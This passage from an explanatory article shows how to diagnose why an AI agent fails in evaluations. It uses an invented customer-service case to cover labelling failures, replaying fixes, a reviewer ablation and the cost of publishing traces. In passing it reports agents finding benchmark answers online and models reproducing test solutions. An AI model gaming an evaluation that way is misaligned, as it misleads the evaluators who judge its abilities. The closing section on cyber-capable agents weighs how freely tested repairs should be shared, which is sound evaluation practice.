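At this point, it also helps to check how the runs ended. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the research lab that makes Docent, describes how GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench in the same harness. Analysis with Docent traced the drop to timeouts, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. The system prompt never mentioned a time limit, so telling the agent about it would be an obvious thing to try before looking for a loss of skill.

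### Choosing runs to read

The corrected success rate is 82% for orders, 79% for billing, 76% for account access and 57% for warranty claims. Even with the wide margins of error on slices of this size, warranty claims appear to be the weakest category. The developer also reads cases from other categories, since a cause of failure that is easy to fix may lie there.

Two people write the error categories from an initial sample of 40 failures, 10 chosen at random from each environment. They avoid taking several failures from one task, because five runs of the same task often fail for the same reason.

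One of them then reads 40 passing runs, half chosen at random and half because they look suspicious. The suspicious ones are of the kinds Dubois and colleagues recommend checking: successes with very few steps, runs that nearly hit a limit, and hard tasks solved by an agent that fails easier ones. In two of the random runs, the harness has dropped something the customer said earlier, but the customer happens to repeat it. The same fault may therefore have caused some of the failures.

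In the invented case, 50 of the 150 tasks have both passes and failures, so the reader can look for the first place where a failed run departs from a successful run of the same task. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a similar procedure for a new model that does worse than an old one. The procedure compares failed and successful runs of the same task, then checks whether avoiding the suspected mistake made a real difference to the successful runs.

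### Labelling the failures

The developer settles on four causes and an "other" category, and a language model assigns one to each of the 200 failures. To check the model's labels, two people independently label eight fresh failures from each of its five categories without seeing its answers. They agree on 34 of the 40, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.81, and resolve the other six by discussion.

The labelling model matches the agreed label in 36 of the 40 runs. Three of its errors look like isolated mistakes, but the fourth reveals a wider problem. The model labelled a run "misjudged the policy" because the agent applied the rule for new furniture to a used sofa. The customer had said that the sofa was used, but the harness had dropped that message before the agent applied the rule. The labelling model missed this cause because it saw the whole conversation, including the message that the agent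 no longer had.

A program can find similar cases because the log holds the exact text sent at each step. It lists 15 runs labeled "misjudged the policy" in which the harness had dropped messages. A person reads all 15 and moves 12 to "lost an earlier detail". That category grows from 18 runs to 30, and "misjudged the policy" shrinks from 92 to 80. These labeling errors run in one direction, which a single accuracy figure of 90% would not have shown.

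Accuracy on easier labels does not indicate accuracy on causes. Dubois and colleagues built a refusal detector that chose the correct label from four options in 99.0% of 400 checked samples. Causes are harder to label because they are often not visible in the text, whereas refusals usually are.

Running the labelling model several times on the same trace can show which labels need human review. Chong and colleagues use such repeats to separate the judge's inconsistency, which changes the verdict between readings of one run, from the agent's, which changes it between runs.

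### Testing two suspected causes

The developer has the resources to test two causes by replay. They choose misjudging the policy because it is the most common cause, and losing an earlier detail because the mechanism is clear and a repair would be simple. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnosis system that offers a way to choose with less work. A language model estimates whether fixing one error alone would prevent the failure, and rates the value of repairing that error as high, medium or low. These ratings are predictions, so they seem better suited to choosing which causes to test than to replacing the test.

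For each cause, the developer takes 20 failed runs and restores each to the step before the mistake. The agent continues five times unchanged and five times with the proposed fix, for 400 replays in all. The fix has to be something the shop could deploy. For misjudged policies, the fix is an instruction to write out every applicable rule before acting. For lost details, it is a short list of the customer's facts and requests that the harness always keeps in the agent's context.

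Where a replay starts affects its result. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 15 of 51 cases when it took over a faulty run right after the error. When it took over at depths of 15 to 25, it recovered in 5 of 34. Both of the shop's fixes would act before the mistake, so the replays start before it too.

Let the rescue rate be the success rate with the fix minus the success rate without it. The invented results are as follows.

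| | Misjudged the policy | Lost an earlier detail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures | 40% (80 runs) | 15% (30 runs) |
| Success of unchanged replays | 22% | 15% |
| Success with the fix | 32% | 75% |
| Rescue rate | 10% | 60% |
| Expected rescues | 8 runs | 18 runs |
| Gain in success rate | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |

Multiplying each share by its rescue rate gives 4% of all failures for the common error and 9% for the rarer one, so the rarer error is the better one to fix first. The new instruction would need a rescue rate of 22.5% to also reach 9%. Most of the lost details (22 of 30) are in billing, so a developer who followed the breakdown by environment would have started in the wrong place.

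This ranking is likely but not certain. With 100 replays in each condition, each rescue rate has a margin of error of at least 11 points. If the instruction really rescued 22% of its failures and the list only 49%, the instruction would be worth slightly more.

A fix can also break runs that used to pass. If it rescues a share r of F failures and breaks a share h of the P passes it affects, the net gain is

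F × r − P × h

The new instruction would apply to all 550 passing runs. If it made 1.5% of them fail, the loss of about eight runs would cancel its expected gain. The list of details only matters when the harness drops messages, which happened in 80 passing runs, so even if it made 5% of those fail, only four would be lost.

A rescue rate depends on both the error and the fix. *SecondChance* (2026) tested whether agents correct earlier errors, and part of its analysis covers errors with a known fix. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents without help corrected actions on the wrong item in 8 of 48 runs, and unwanted changes and wrong values once each. Agents with a plan corrected actions on the wrong item in 11 of 48 runs, unwanted changes in 57 of 156, and wrong values in 2 of 24, so unwanted changes became the error corrected at the highest rate. Similarly, a stronger model might rescue 40%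 of the shop's misjudged policies, or 32 runs, which would put them at the top of the list.

### Removing the reviewer

A second model reviews every database change. In 20 failed runs, it blocked a correct action, and the agent then unnecessarily handed the customer over to staff. For the ablation, the developer switches this reviewer off and repeats all 750 diagnosis runs.

Without the reviewer, the agent passes 553, compared with 550 before. The total barely changes because two effects nearly cancel out. Unnecessary handovers fall from 20 to 4, but refunds that the policy forbids rise from 6 to 19. Deleting the reviewer would therefore reduce a nuisance but lose money directly.

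In the log, 12 of the 20 handovers followed a block on something other than a refund, such as a change of address. If the reviewer checked only refunds, and those 12 cases succeeded at the same rate as without the reviewer (16 in 20), about 10 more runs would succeed. Nobody has run this version of the agent yet, so the estimate needs its own test.

### From causes to fixes

The invented results now fit in one table, ordered by expected gain where the developer has an estimate.

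| Cause | Share of failures | Evidence | Expected gain | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost an earlier detail | 15% | Replays: 15% succeed unchanged, 75% with the fix | 18 runs (2.4 points) | Keep a list of details that the harness never drops |
| Handed over unnecessarily | 10% | Ablation: 20 cases fall to 4, but forbidden refunds rise by 13 | About 10 runs (1.3 points) | Have the reviewer check only refunds |
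| Misjudged the policy | 40% | Replays: 22% succeed unchanged, 32% with the fix | 8 runs (1.1 points), possibly none | Try a stronger model before adding the instruction |
| Didn't find the rule | 20% | Search log: the right document never appeared | Unknown, at most 40 runs (5.3 points) | Supply the right document to measure the headroom |
| Other | 15% | Reading only, no cause with more than six runs | Unknown | None yet |

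The shares depend on assigning each failure exactly one cause. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair faulty computer services, counted its 1,948 failures in two ways. Agents declared the problem solved too early in 756 failures (39%), but that class contained only 466 (24%) when each failure was counted only under the first rule it matched. A developer who multiplies a share by a rescue rate has to use the same counting rule for both.

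The gains also can't simply be added up, because an agent that remembers a customer's details may still misjudge a policy later in the same conversation.

The last step is the held-out test, which can catch serious harm but can't directly confirm a gain of 2.4 points. With five runs of each of the 50 tasks before and after the fix, chance differences between runs alone produce a margin of error of up to 8 points.

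The developer can get a clearer answer by testing the fix on the tasks it should affect. A program finds eight held-out tasks whose conversations usually exceed the harness's limit. If lost details cause a quarter of their runs to fail, as in the diagnosis set, the fix should raise their success rate by about 15 points. Running each task 25 times with the fix and 25 times without it gives a margin of error of at most 10 points. Before adopting the fix, the shop must still check that it causes no clear drop in the success rate on the full held-out set.

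### What existing tools provide

Much of this work no longer requires custom software. *Inspect Scout*, an open-source tool from Meridian Labs, searches traces with text patterns or language models and can import traces from several other logging systems. One of its standard examples checks for misconfigured environments that kept the agent from finishing its task. Scout also compares automatic labels with human ones.

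Docent can group failures into categories and divide those further until each is specific enough to act on. Its report cites the runs behind each claim, which makes the claims easier to check. Transluce suggests asking for failure modes that are common ("prevalent") and specific enough to give the developer a clear next step ("actionable"). Misjudged policies would top the shop's list by that standard, because it doesn't include how often the next step works. The developer still has to run the replays to get a rescue rate.

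### Depth against cost

The invented evaluation takes 2,550 runs and replays: 1,000 at the start, 400 to test the two causes, 750 for the ablation and 400 on the eight held-out tasks. Zhang and colleagues spent $216 on 1,800 coding runs, or $0.12 each, while the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs cost about $1.84 each. At those prices, the evaluation would cost between about $300 and $4,700.

The reading takes about 64 hours, assuming about 22 minutes per trace, as AgentRx's annotators needed. Reading all 750 diagnosis runs would take 275 hours. NIST's evaluators had too many benchmarks and models to review every trace by hand for cheating, so they used language models to help. Anthropic accepts that manual review doesn't scale but still tells teams to read traces regularly to find out whether failures were fair.

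A small team could reasonably drop the ablation first, since it uses almost a third of the runs and yields only the second-best fix. Skipping the checks on the test would be a mistake, because they took little reading and changed 42 verdicts.

### Publishing traces

Publishing the traces would let outsiders check the labels and test other explanations for failures. Burnell and colleagues asked for this kind of release, and Zhang and colleagues want developers to disclose whether others can audit a failure after the run. But the trace of a successful run contains a solution to the task, so publishing it could expose the answer to models and agents tested later. Models have reproduced solutions from SWE-bench Verified, and agents have found benchmark answers online during a test.

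A workable compromise is to publish the results and traces for the 150 diagnosis tasks, stop using those tasks for scores, and keep the 50 held-out tasks private. The shop would then have to write 150 new tasks, though templates could reduce the work. Some documents in Sierra's banking test start out with placeholders, which the designers later replace with concrete values. New values would make memorised amounts useless, although an agent could still remember the steps. If any tasks come from real conversations, the shop also has to remove customers' personal details before publishing.

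Even private held-out tasks become less reliable as the developer keeps using scores on them to choose fixes, so the shop should replace some of the tasks after a few rounds.

### Feedback on dangerous abilities

A furniture shop can share its diagnosis with little risk, but the same methods also work on agents that attack computer systems. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* describes using Docent to find that packages were missing from the environment of InterCode, a benchmark often used to assess cyber risk. Adding the missing packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

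Safety evaluators want such findings because a fixable fault can make a capable model look harmless. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends looking for calls to unavailable tools, because supplying those tools can bring out a model's full capabilities.

The objection is that an attacker wants the same improvement, and could use a table that lists each cause of failure with a tested repair and its rescue rate to build a better attack agent. The danger depends on how hard each finding is to rediscover. Anyone who tries to run such an agent will soon notice a missing package, so publishing that finding helps an attacker very little. But publishing a repair that took experts weeks of replays to find would save an attacker those weeks. Evaluators could publish the corrected success rate and the kinds of fault they removed, and share the tested repairs only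 with the model's developer and other evaluators who need to check the result.
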